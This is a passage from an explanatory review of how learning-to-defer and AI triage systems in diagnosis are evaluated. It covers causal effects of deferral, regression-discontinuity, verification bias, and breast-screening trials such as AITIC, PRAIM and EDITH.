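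In another respect, perfect deferral is too low a standard. It can only choose between two finished answers, so it misses cases in which neither the model nor the expert is right alone but both have useful information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes an artificial task with four possible answers, in which the model sees one of two clues and the expert sees the other. Each clue rules out only half of the answers. If the model and the expert guess independently between the remaining two, each is right half the time, and perfect deferral is right 75% of the time. Combining the clues gives the correct answer every time.

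### Advice on every case

Under all the rules above, the clinician doesn't see the model's answer. Another control arm shows the clinician that answer on every case. Comparing this arm with always deferring isolates the effect of the advice. Comparing it with the actual rule shows whether dividing the cases works better than having a clinician read all of them with the model's advice. In the example, reading them all would take 1,000 readings instead of 200.

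An evaluator cannot calculate this arm's results from the stored answers, because clinicians may answer differently when they see the advice. The arm needs new readings, ideally with the advice shown on randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes such a design and applies it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk score's recommendation in about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random. Showing the recommendation raised agreement with it from 70% to 75.5% but did not significantly change the judges' error rate.

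Their design also deals with a problem that arises in screening. A court learns whether someone would have offended after an unconditional release only if the judge grants one. Similarly, a screening programme biopsies only the women it recalls. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that, with randomisation, an evaluator can still estimate the difference in error rates between decisions with and without advice. Neither error rate is known, but the unknown part is the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

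The trial had no arm in which the risk-scoring algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only ranges for how its error rate would have differed from the judges'. The ranges were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judges, largely by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it.

### Arms in bandit problems

Papers on learning to defer also use "arm" in a sense that comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a bandit problem, an arm is one action available for a single case, and only the chosen action's result is seen, just as a gambler sees what one machine pays but not what the others would have paid. A control arm, by contrast, is a rule applied to all the patients.

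Deferral can be treated as one more action available to the system. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) adds "defer" to the machine's possible recommendations and treats the human as a fixed decision-maker who does not learn. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), action 0 uses the model's own prediction, and each other action uses a particular expert's answer. After acting, the system may receive only the loss of the action it chose ("bandit feedback") or the loss of every action ("full information").

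A hospital can often run the model cheaply on deferred cases, but it must pay clinicians to read the cases the system retains. This difference in cost determines which effects the hospital can measure from its ordinary records.

### Deferral as a treatment

Palomba and colleagues apply the methods researchers use to measure a drug's effect, with deferral as the treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the clinician diagnoses it and one if the model does, scored 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The causal effect of deferring a case is the clinician's score minus the model's: +1 if only the clinician is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

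If the hospital has stored the model's answer to a deferred case, an evaluator can see both potential outcomes, whereas a researcher testing a drug sees only one for each patient. The effect of deferring these cases is then the clinician's accuracy on them minus the model's. In the example, this is 78% minus 71%, or 7 percentage points.

This effect is larger than the gain for the whole system, because the system and the model give the same answer on every retained case. Those cases add nothing to the difference between the two, so

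system accuracy − model accuracy = (clinician's correct answers − model's correct answers on deferred cases) / all cases

Multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by the number of deferred cases gives

system accuracy − model accuracy = deferral rate × effect on deferred cases

In the example this is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 percentage points. The same equation holds for diseased patients alone. The system defers 40% of them, and the clinician's sensitivity on the deferred ones is 15 points higher than the model's, so the system's overall sensitivity is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points higher than the model's (85% instead of 79%).

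If a company publishes only the accuracy of its deferring system, the accuracy of the model alone, and the deferral rate, an outsider can calculate the effect of deferral on the deferred cases by dividing the gain in accuracy by the deferral rate.

In a hospital where clinicians now read every case, the gain from a deferring system is its coverage times the model's accuracy advantage on the cases it retains. The model is right on 95% of these cases and the clinician on 90%, so at 80% coverage the gain is 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points, or 40 fewer errors per 1,000 patients. This calculation requires the clinician's answers on the retained cases, which hospitals rarely have.

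Even with all the answers, 200 deferred patients are too few for a precise estimate. If the model's errors were unrelated to the clinician's within the diseased and healthy groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point effect would run from about −1 to 15 points, so the hospital could not rule out that deferral had made no difference.

### Airspace opacity on chest X-rays

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on five datasets. One dataset contains about 4,400 chest X-rays, of which about 880 formed the test set. The task was to classify each X-ray by whether it showed airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The human answer for each X-ray came from one of several experts, picked at random.

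The paper highlights the Realizable Surrogate method, which trains the model and the deferral rule together. It reached the highest accuracy of the seven methods on this dataset. At a target coverage of 80%, its effect on deferred cases was 0.209, meaning the experts were right 20.9 percentage points more often than the model on the X-rays it deferred.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never defer | 83.2% |
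| Always defer | 87.1% |
| Realizable Surrogate at 80% target coverage | 87.0% |

The gain over the model alone is 3.8 points, which implies an actual deferral rate of about 18%. Random deferral at that rate would have reached about 83.9%, so the rule chose cases to defer better than chance. But the system was no more accurate than the experts reading every X-ray, so a hospital where experts already do that would benefit only from the work saved.

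A large effect on deferred cases does not necessarily mean a good system. Realizable Surrogate had its largest effect at 80% coverage but its highest accuracy, 90.2%, at 40% coverage. The effect at 40% coverage was only 12.3 points, but it applied to about three times as many cases. Asymmetric SoftMax, another of the seven methods, had an effect of 88.7 points at 80% coverage. Its model was right on only 51.2% of all X-rays, so the experts easily did better on the deferred ones. The whole system was 63.2% accurate, far worse than always deferring.

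Deferring by the model's confidence alone reached 89.1% at the same target coverage, compared with 87.0% for Realizable Surrogate. Part of this difference is because each method used a separately trained model, and the confidence rule's model was better to begin with (84.8% against 83.2%). With 880 test X-rays, chance could explain the rest. Still, the learned rule showed no advantage over the confidence rule at this target coverage.

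### Results for men and women

At 80% coverage, the effect on deferred cases was 0.262 for men and 0.145 for women. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female patients.

The p-value for women was about 0.005, which would normally count as significant. But the researchers ran 665 tests across their datasets, methods and coverages, and that many tests will produce some low p-values by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.000075. Of the two results, only the one for men met this stricter limit.

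Showing that the effect differs between the two groups requires a test of the difference between the effects. It is not enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. The effects differ by 11.7 points, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 5 points for each, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 26 points. This interval includes zero even without correcting for multiple tests, so the data are compatible with equal effects.

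Other results in the same paper also suggest caution. At 60% coverage, the effects were 15.5 points for men and 14.0 for women. With another method, One-vs-All, the effect at 80% coverage was slightly larger for women (18.8 points against 17.5). Even if the effect were really smaller for women, their diagnoses could be just as accurate, because the effect is smaller wherever the model is already good.

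### The regression-discontinuity design

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are missing. For example, a company may refuse to release them to an outside auditor because they were never the system's official output. If the clinician's answers on retained cases are missing too, both potential outcomes are not observed for any case.

Palomba and colleagues then use a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Suppose a system defers every case with a reject score of at least 0.60. A case that scores 0.61 goes to the clinician and one that scores 0.59 stays with the model, although the two cases hardly differ. If the clinician is right on 84% of the cases just above the threshold and the model on 80% of those just below it, deferral improves accuracy by about 4 percentage points for cases at the threshold. To estimate this difference,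 the evaluator fits a line to the accuracy on each side, giving most weight to the cases nearest the threshold, and measures the gap between the lines at that point.

The estimate applies only to cases at the threshold, where the effect may differ greatly from the average over all deferred cases. If a hospital has chosen its threshold to maximise accuracy, the effect there should be close to zero, since otherwise it could do better by moving the threshold. A result near zero may therefore mean the threshold is well placed, not that deferral is useless. A positive result suggests deferring more cases, and a negative one fewer. If the hospital has capped deferrals because it is short of clinicians, the effect at the threshold may well be positive.

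In a simulation with 50,000 cases, system accuracy was highest at a coverage of 40%. The estimated effect at the threshold was −36 points at a coverage of 20%, where the system deferred too much, and +49 points at 60%, where it deferred too little.

On the chest X-rays at 80% coverage, the estimate was 7.7 points and not significant. It is smaller than the average effect of 20.9 points, as expected if the rule defers the most suitable cases first. But few of the 880 test X-rays lie close to the threshold, so the estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. A hospital would need many more cases, or data from several sites that use the same model with different thresholds. If the clinicians at those sites are similar, the method can also cover cases between the thresholds.

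### Missing answers and random abstention

Another way to handle missing answers is to estimate how accurate a classifier would be if it had to answer every case, as Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) do in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*. This is possible only if each case has some chance of being answered. If the classifier always abstains on a certain kind of image, the data can't show how accurate it would be on those images.

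The method first uses the cases the classifier answered to predict its score on every case. It then corrects these predictions using their errors on the answered cases, giving more weight to cases the classifier was unlikely to answer. The estimate is "doubly robust", which here means that errors in the predicted scores and in the estimated chances of an answer distort it less than they would if the method used only one of these two quantities.

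In a simulation with 2,000 cases, one classifier was 86% accurate overall and another 74%. On the cases each one answered, they were 86% and 81% accurate, so leaving out the abstentions shrank the gap from 12 points to 5. When the doubly robust method used flexible models for its two estimates, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference in about 5% of 1,000 repetitions, as expected. When it used simple linear models, the intervals missed the true difference in every repetition.

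Palomba and colleagues object that deferring patients at random is impractical or unethical. That is a good argument against randomly assigning difficult cases to a model, but a hospital can add randomness without taking a clinician away from anyone. It can run the model silently on deferred cases and ask clinicians to read a random sample of the retained ones. If it samples 5%, each reading represents 20 retained cases. The main difficulty is that the sample would include few patients with the disease. In the example, a 5% sample would include about three of the 60 diseased patients that the model retains, so the hospital would need 20,000 patients to get 60 in the sample.

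### Continuity at the threshold

The regression-discontinuity estimate assumes that if either the model or the clinician read the cases on both sides of the threshold, that reader's accuracy would change smoothly across it. This is plausible for the model, but the clinician's accuracy could jump if clinicians try harder on cases they know the model has deferred.

If a hospital wants to know the effect of deferral in practice, the estimate correctly includes the extra effort, which is part of that effect. But the estimate is too high as a measure of how well clinicians would do in ordinary reading.

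Staff could also influence which side of the threshold a case falls on. A technician who wants a radiologist to see a patient might repeat an X-ray until the score crosses the threshold. Patients just above the threshold would then differ from those just below it in ways the score does not show.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, but some of its consequences are testable. Palomba and colleagues looked for jumps in accuracy at false thresholds, where the decision-maker doesn't change, and found none on the X-rays. They also replaced the real outcomes with coin tosses and again found no effect. This second check is weak because coin tosses are unrelated to the patients, so they would show no jump even if the patients on each side of the threshold were completely different. Comparing the patients' ages on each side would be more informative.

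A further test looks for an unusual number of cases on one side of the threshold. On the X-rays, it gave a warning at coverages above 70%, including the 80% used for the main results. In some of the other datasets, the researchers traced such warnings to reject scores that cluster around a few values. If the same is true here, nobody manipulated the scores, but the cases on either side of the threshold may be less alike than the method assumes. This affects only the 7.7-point estimate, because the 20.9-point effect uses both answers on each deferred case and does not need the continuity assumption.

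### Effects of one case on another

All these calculations assume that deferring one patient does not change the result for another. This assumption is doubtful when the same few clinicians read all the deferred cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system whose experts have limited capacity, so the downside of deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting.

The table at the start of this section also assumes that the clinician gives the same answers whether they read 200 patients or 1,000. If reading 1,000 patients causes fatigue, always deferring would produce more than 124 errors, and the table understates the benefit of selective deferral. But the 200 deferred patients are harder on average, and a clinician who sees only these patients may read them differently. If the clinician's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 71%, the gain over the model alone would disappear.

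A hospital cannot measure the size of these effects from stored readings. It has to change the workload, for instance by switching deferral on for whole days rather than for single patients.

### Information that only the clinician has

A clinician may know things that the model does not. Mozannar and Sontag mention information withheld from the model for privacy reasons, and a doctor at the bedside can also notice how ill a patient looks. This makes a good deferral rule harder to learn, because the rule's inputs do not show which patients the clinician's extra information will be useful for.

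Patient information missing from the data does not distort the measured effect of deferral on deferred cases if both the model's and the clinician's answers are on file, because the clinician's answer already reflects everything the clinician knew. It also does not affect which cases are deferred, as long as the deferral rule uses only data that the evaluator also has. But it can affect this if staff can override the rule. If nurses send patients who look ill to a doctor even when the model would have kept them, the deferred patients will differ from the retained ones in a way that the data do not show, and comparing similar-looking cases from the two groups will be misleading.

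Hidden information is a greater problem for systems that recommend treatments, because a treatment changes what happens to the patient and the records show only the result of the treatment the patient received. With diagnosis, an evaluator can mark both answers against one reference standard, since neither answer changes whether the patient has the disease.

In a small example from Gao and Yin, half of the patients gain 2 points with a treatment and 0 without it, while the other half gain 0 with it and 1 without it. The records do not show which half a patient belongs to, but clinicians can usually tell, and they choose the better option 80% of the time.

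| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Clinicians decide | 1.2 |
| Treat everyone | 1.0 |
| Treat everyone, as estimated from the records | 1.6 |

The estimate of the treatment's benefit from the records is too high because the clinicians mostly treated the patients who would benefit. An algorithm that relied on this estimate would treat everyone and never defer, and patients would do worse.

To guard against this, Gao and Yin assume a limit, Γ, on how far hidden information can shift the odds that a patient gets the treatment. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1 and the true odds for patients who benefit are 4 to 1, so Γ is 4. Given the records and this limit, the gain from treating everyone could be as low as 1.0. That is below the clinicians' 1.2, so the method correctly leaves the decision to them.

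Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, use the same kind of limit to calculate a range for how much each patient might benefit. They propose deferring when the range is too wide to support a recommendation. The range also widens for patients who are unlike anyone in the data, and for those whose closest matches all had the treatment or all went without it.

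Both methods depend on Γ, which a hospital cannot determine from treatment records alone. If the hospital sets Γ too low, the algorithm will keep patients whom clinicians would treat better. If it sets Γ very high, almost any result becomes possible, so the system defers nearly everyone.

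## Control arms in clinical studies

Researchers need a control arm of real patients to learn how radiologists read once a system selects their cases, and what happens to a patient whose images nobody reads. The fixed rules in the previous section cannot show either, because they use stored answers. In a paired study, every examination goes through both strategies. In a randomised study, researchers assign each patient to one strategy at random. In an observational study, clinicians use whichever strategy they like, and researchers compare the two groups of patients afterwards.

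| Design | Missed disease that researchers can see | Patients' later care | Main threat to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | At once, if the other strategy finds it; otherwise only later | Follows both strategies together | Disease that both strategies miss, and readers who know there is a second reading |
| Randomised | Only later, through symptoms or the next screen | Follows the assigned strategy | Too few cases of disease, and habits that readers carry from one group to the other |
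| Observational | Only later, through symptoms or the next screen | Follows the strategy the clinicians chose | Clinicians who choose the strategy according to the case |

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects whether a patient gets the reference standard. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the PSA level is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. Deferring systems have the same problem with the cases they don't defer. A patient whom the model clears without a human reading rarely gets a confirming test, because no clinician has seen a finding that would prompt one.

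In the example of 1,000 patients, the system gives 154 positive results, of which 85 are correct, and misses 15 diseased patients. If the hospital does further tests only on those 154 patients and assumes that everyone else is healthy, the 15 missed patients count as correct negatives, so sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 85%. Specificity hardly changes (92.5% instead of 92.3%).

Bias can also arise when patients get different reference standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, only 57 had angiography, the reference standard, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. Breast screening also relies on follow-up for most women.

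Follow-up can make the model look better than the clinician. Suppose the clinician in the example tells patients to come back if their symptoms persist. Six of the 12 diseased patients whom the clinician missed return, but none of the three whom the model missed do. The model's sensitivity on retained cases then appears to be 100% instead of the true 95%, and the clinician's sensitivity on deferred cases appears to be 82% instead of the true 70%.

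Statistical corrections estimate how common disease is among patients who did not have the reference standard, using the results of those who did. The simulation study found these corrections inadequate when a test has few false negatives, as a hospital would hope of a model that clears patients. Suppose the hospital gives the reference standard to a random tenth of the 706 patients whom the model declares healthy. There is a 73% chance that this sample contains none of the three patients the model missed, and the model's estimated sensitivity would then be 100%. If the sample contains one, the hospital would estimate that the model missed about ten patients and has a sensitivity of 85%.

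### The paired design in AITIC

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, dealt with part of this problem by having radiologists read the mammograms that the AI cleared. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the same examinations, from 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading without AI. In the other, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Those scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

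OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives the counts.

| | Ordinary double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

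The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and detected 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The preset limit was a relative increase of 5%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recall. This works out to about 220 extra recalls and 30 extra cancers detected.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and ordinary double reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 had scores of 1 to 7. With only the AI strategy, these 11 would have gone undetected until the women developed symptoms or came to a later screen.

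### Triage and AI support in AITIC

The AI strategy both removed low-scoring examinations from the worklist (triage) and gave radiologists AI support on the rest. A hospital might want only one of these changes, so it matters which one caused the results.

The published counts largely separate the effect of triage from that of AI-supported reading. Triage alone can only lose cancers, because it never recalls anyone. It missed the 11 with low scores, or 5.6% of the cancers that double reading found. Radiologists reading with AI support found all 54 extra cancers but missed 13 that the unaided readers found, for a net gain of 41.

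Some of the 54 and the 13 probably reflect ordinary variation, since two readings of the same mammogram often differ even without AI. But chance alone would tend to split these 67 cancers about evenly, and would be very unlikely to produce a split of 54 to 13.

The net gain in cancers detected was smaller with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build up a picture in layers, than with ordinary digital mammograms. Of the 11 cancers lost to triage, nine were among the 13,968 women who had tomosynthesis. The published rates imply a net gain of about two cancers in this group, so the supported readings gained about 11. Among the 17,333 women who had ordinary digital mammograms, triage lost two cancers and the supported readings gained about 30.

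Retrospective studies of triage have found similar results. An editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which triage would have removed about 70% of the reading and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. In Bergan and colleagues' study of Norwegian mammograms, leaving those with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have missed 3.1%. Both figures are lower than AITIC's 5.6%, but AITIC's figure is based on only 11 missed cancers, so its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%.

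The saving in workload came entirely from triage. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate AI, lists no change in the number of readings for earlier studies that only gave radiologists AI support. The rise in recalls must have come from the supported readings. If triage removed any recalls, the supported readings added more than the overall increase.

Local rules may have made the rise larger. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, reports that a woman there is recalled if either radiologist wants it, with no discussion or third opinion. A false alarm that AI prompts in one reader therefore leads directly to a recall. The study also reports that the programme introduced AI support in March 2021, a year before AITIC began. Radiologists used to the software may have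 read less well without it, which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI strategy.

A third arm would separate the two effects. It would use the same triage, but two radiologists would read the remaining examinations without AI support.

| Strategy | Triage | AI support | Readings | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | No | No | 62,602 | 198 |
| Proposed third arm | Yes | No | 22,768 | 187, if readers behave as before |
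| AITIC's AI strategy | Yes | Yes | 22,768 | 228 |

The figure of 187 comes from the existing unaided readings, minus the 11 cancers with low scores. But those radiologists were reading every mammogram, and they might read differently after triage, when cancer would be more than twice as common in the examinations they read. The difference between the third arm and ordinary double reading would include any such change, while the difference from AITIC's AI strategy would be the effect of AI support. The third arm would have increased the trial's total readings by about a quarter.

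### Interval cancers in a paired trial

The published results of AITIC do not include interval cancers, and OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess them. A woman could have further tests if either strategy flagged her. Ordinary double reading found the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, so they did not become interval cancers. The trial therefore cannot show how many interval cancers a programme would have if it used only the AI strategy.

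Interval cancers among these women would still be useful, because both strategies missed them. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* distinguishes a participant's true disease status from the observed status, which includes only disease that a test or symptoms reveal. If 60 interval cancers appeared, the observed total would be 312, and sensitivity would be 63% for ordinary double reading and 73% for the AI strategy. The ratio of the two sensitivities would stay at 1.15 however many appeared, because they share a denominator.

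*Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that a paired trial can favour the wrong test when researchers compare areas under the ROC curve, which combine sensitivity and specificity over all thresholds. The bias arises because only people with a suspicious result or symptoms get the invasive confirmatory test. Comparing the number of cancers each test detects, as a ratio, avoids this bias but does not give either test's actual sensitivity.

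### The observational design in PRAIM

The PRAIM study followed the use of AI in Germany's breast screening programme, where radiologists decided for each examination whether to use it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

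The software in PRAIM tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, including the ones tagged normal, so the study tested AI support rather than deferral.

An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI software. The AI group had 260,739 women, but both readers used the software for only 107,769 of them. The control group had 201,079 women, for whom neither reader submitted a report through the software.

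Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing which software to use. Some read the examinations tagged normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. One reason was that the AI software at first could not enlarge all four views of the breasts together. Switching put more of the cancers in the control group. The software had tagged 59.4% of the AI group's examinations as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's.

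Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated each examination's chance of being in the AI group based on which radiologists read it and whether it had the "normal" tag. They then weighted each examination by its estimated chance of having been in the other group, a method called overlap weighting.

Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 mammograms, and AI has no effect on what they find. The software tags 600 as normal, none of which shows cancer, and the other 400 include ten cancers. The radiologists use AI for 90% of the mammograms tagged normal and 40% of the others.

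| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 540 | 60 |
| Not tagged normal | 160 | 240 |
| Cancers detected | 4 | 6 |
| Cancers per 1,000, unweighted | 5.7 | 20 |
| Weight if tagged normal | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight if not tagged normal | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cancers per 1,000, weighted | 16 | 16 |

Without weights, AI appears to miss most cancers. Weighting removes this false difference between the groups by giving each the equivalent of 54 normal and 96 other examinations.

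In PRAIM itself, the adjustment changed the results a great deal.

| | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjusted increase in detection has a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. For recalls, the adjustment turned a clear increase into a slight decrease that chance could explain. The unadjusted figures are certainly biased, so this reversal doesn't show that the adjusted ones are wrong, but the conclusion about recalls depends on the adjustment being right.

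The adjustment used only the tag, not the underlying score or anything the radiologists noticed in the image. A radiologist who saw a suspicious shadow could still switch software before submitting the report, and two examinations without the tag can carry very different risks. Among untagged examinations, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group exceeded the safety net's threshold, a difference too large to be due to chance. This gap may reflect differences between radiologists or sites, which the weighting takes into account. Otherwise, the AI group had more cancers to find. Weighting by the score would be a stricter check.

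Among many other checks, Eisemann and colleagues added age, breast density and screening round to the adjustment, which left the increase in detection at 17.6%. They also replaced the AI with a placebo that should have no effect and estimated an effect of 0.8%, which they took to mean that no confounding remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

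Part of the evidence comes from the AI group alone. Radiologists in that group changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net warnings, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

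The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Leaving those examinations unread is the strategy closest to deferral, but it again combines triage with AI support. Triage would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the examinations tagged normal in the AI group.

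Those 20 may undercount the cancers that could have been found. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. The tag may have made them less careful, or they may have switched to the other software whenever a "normal" examination looked suspicious. The difference is also barely larger than chance would explain. Cancers that both readers missed would appear later as interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues left to a follow-up after two to three years.

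### Randomised groups

Randomisation avoids the selection problem that PRAIM had, because neither the radiologist nor the image influences which strategy a woman gets. It also lets each woman's care follow a single strategy, as in the MASAI trial, so researchers can compare interval cancers between the groups.

The disadvantage of randomisation is that nobody gives a second answer on the same examination. AITIC could directly count the 11 cancers lost to triage, but a randomised trial that compared only overall detection rates would need nearly 800,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size.

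Researchers can recover much of this information by running the AI silently on the control group. They then know which women in that group the AI would have cleared, and how many cancers double reading found among them. Lång, who leads MASAI, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team is running its AI on the control group's examinations to compare the two groups separately at low and high risk. Researchers can then also follow the low-risk women in both groups for interval cancers, which shows the effect of less reading on these women specifically.

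People may also behave differently if they know which group they are in. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* deals with randomised trials in which screening attendance differs between the groups. Researchers can avoid this difference by not telling women which screening strategy they have been assigned.

### The design of EDITH

The UK's EDITH trial is a much larger randomised study. Zhang's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), describes its start in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment had begun. The trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). It randomises whole clinic days, not individual women,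 to one of three arms.

| Arm | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Control | Two human readers |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, then AI |
| AI triage | One human reader if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, two if high |

In the triage arm, readers see the AI's rating, and examinations with a very high score always go to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel makes the final decision. According to EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), women can opt out but do not know which group they are in. Each centre has a short introductory period for readers to get used to seeing AI results.

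The analysis keeps every woman in the arm she was randomly assigned to, even if the AI could not read her mammogram. Women with breast implants, for instance, get ordinary double reading but still count in their assigned arm. The results will therefore include mammograms the AI could not read, as they would in routine use. AITIC excluded women with breast implants, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

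EDITH can estimate the effect of each AI arm as a whole, compared with double reading. An AI arm passes on recalls if it causes no more than two extra per 1,000 women. AITIC's strategy caused about seven, so it would have failed. The researchers regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and the registration defines the null hypothesis as any difference smaller than that. Taken literally, with 220,000 women per arm and about eight cancers detected per 1,000, this test would require an observed gain of at least 1.5 per 1,000, and a true gain of exactly one would almost always fail. The researchers may instead intend an ordinary test against no difference.

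The registered analysis compares each AI arm only with the control arm. Randomisation would also allow a fair comparison between the two AI arms, with a margin of error of at least 0.5 cancers per 1,000.

The EDITH trial also cannot show what happens when nobody reads the low-risk mammograms, because at least one person reads every mammogram. It cannot separate the effect of triage from the effect of seeing the AI's rating, because the triage arm always includes both. And it cannot show how much the AI's choice of mammograms contributes, because no arm gives a second reader to the same share of mammograms, chosen at random.

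The same centres run all three arms, so radiologists may carry habits from AI days into control days. If working with AI teaches them to spot subtle cancers, the control arm will improve and the measured benefit of AI will shrink. If they come to rely on it, the control arm will get worse and the benefit will look larger.

Comparisons between AI products will be weaker than those between the arms, because each centre uses one randomly chosen product and only a few centres will use any given one. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will therefore run the participating companies' products on stored mammograms from the main study. This comparison is again subject to verification bias. If a woman's mammogram would have been flagged only by a product her centre was not using, she will not have been recalled, and her cancer will count only if it is found during follow-up. The main analysis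 of detection and recall will also come before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis will wait until all the women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up.

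## How clinicians perform on the cases they are handed

Most evaluations of deferral replay stored readings. Clinicians read a set of cases in the ordinary way, and a researcher later applies a deferral rule to them. The stored reading of each deferred case then stands in for what the clinician would have done. CoDoC's results came from a replay of this kind. The method assumes that clinicians' answers on ordinary cases predict their answers on deferred ones, which is true only if a clinician's answer to a case does not depend on any of the following:

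- the other cases in the list
- whether the clinician knows that the model deferred the case
- whether the clinician sees the model's answer
- how many cases the clinician has already read

Deferral can change all of these. In the example of 1,000 patients, the clinician reads 200 cases instead of 1,000, and 20% of those cases show disease instead of 10%. The clinician may also know that a model deferred them.

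### Over-deferral of the rarer class

A model is usually less confident about a class that is rare in its training data, so a deferral rule tends to send a larger share of those cases to the clinician. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this on chest X-rays, where pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) made up 3.21% of the training cases. They set each of three rules to defer 10% of X-rays. Selective Prediction defers when the model's own confidence is low. Compare Confidence also predicts the human's errors and defers according to the difference. Realizable Surrogate is the joint-training method that Palomba and colleagues tested.

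| Rule | Share of pneumothorax cases deferred | Implied share of pneumothorax among deferred X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable Surrogate | 38.1% | 12% |
| Compare Confidence | 46% | 15% |
| Selective Prediction | 48.3% | 16% |

The last column assumes that pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was as common in the test X-rays as in training. Deferring more of the diseased patients can be reasonable, because missing a pneumothorax is a serious error. But it also means that about one in seven X-rays on the radiologist's list is positive, instead of one in 31.

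Even so, most of the deferred X-rays are from healthy patients. If a rule deferred every pneumothorax case, those cases would make up only 32% of the deferred X-rays. For a class to make up 90% of deferred cases at a 10% deferral rate, it must account for at least 9% of all cases.

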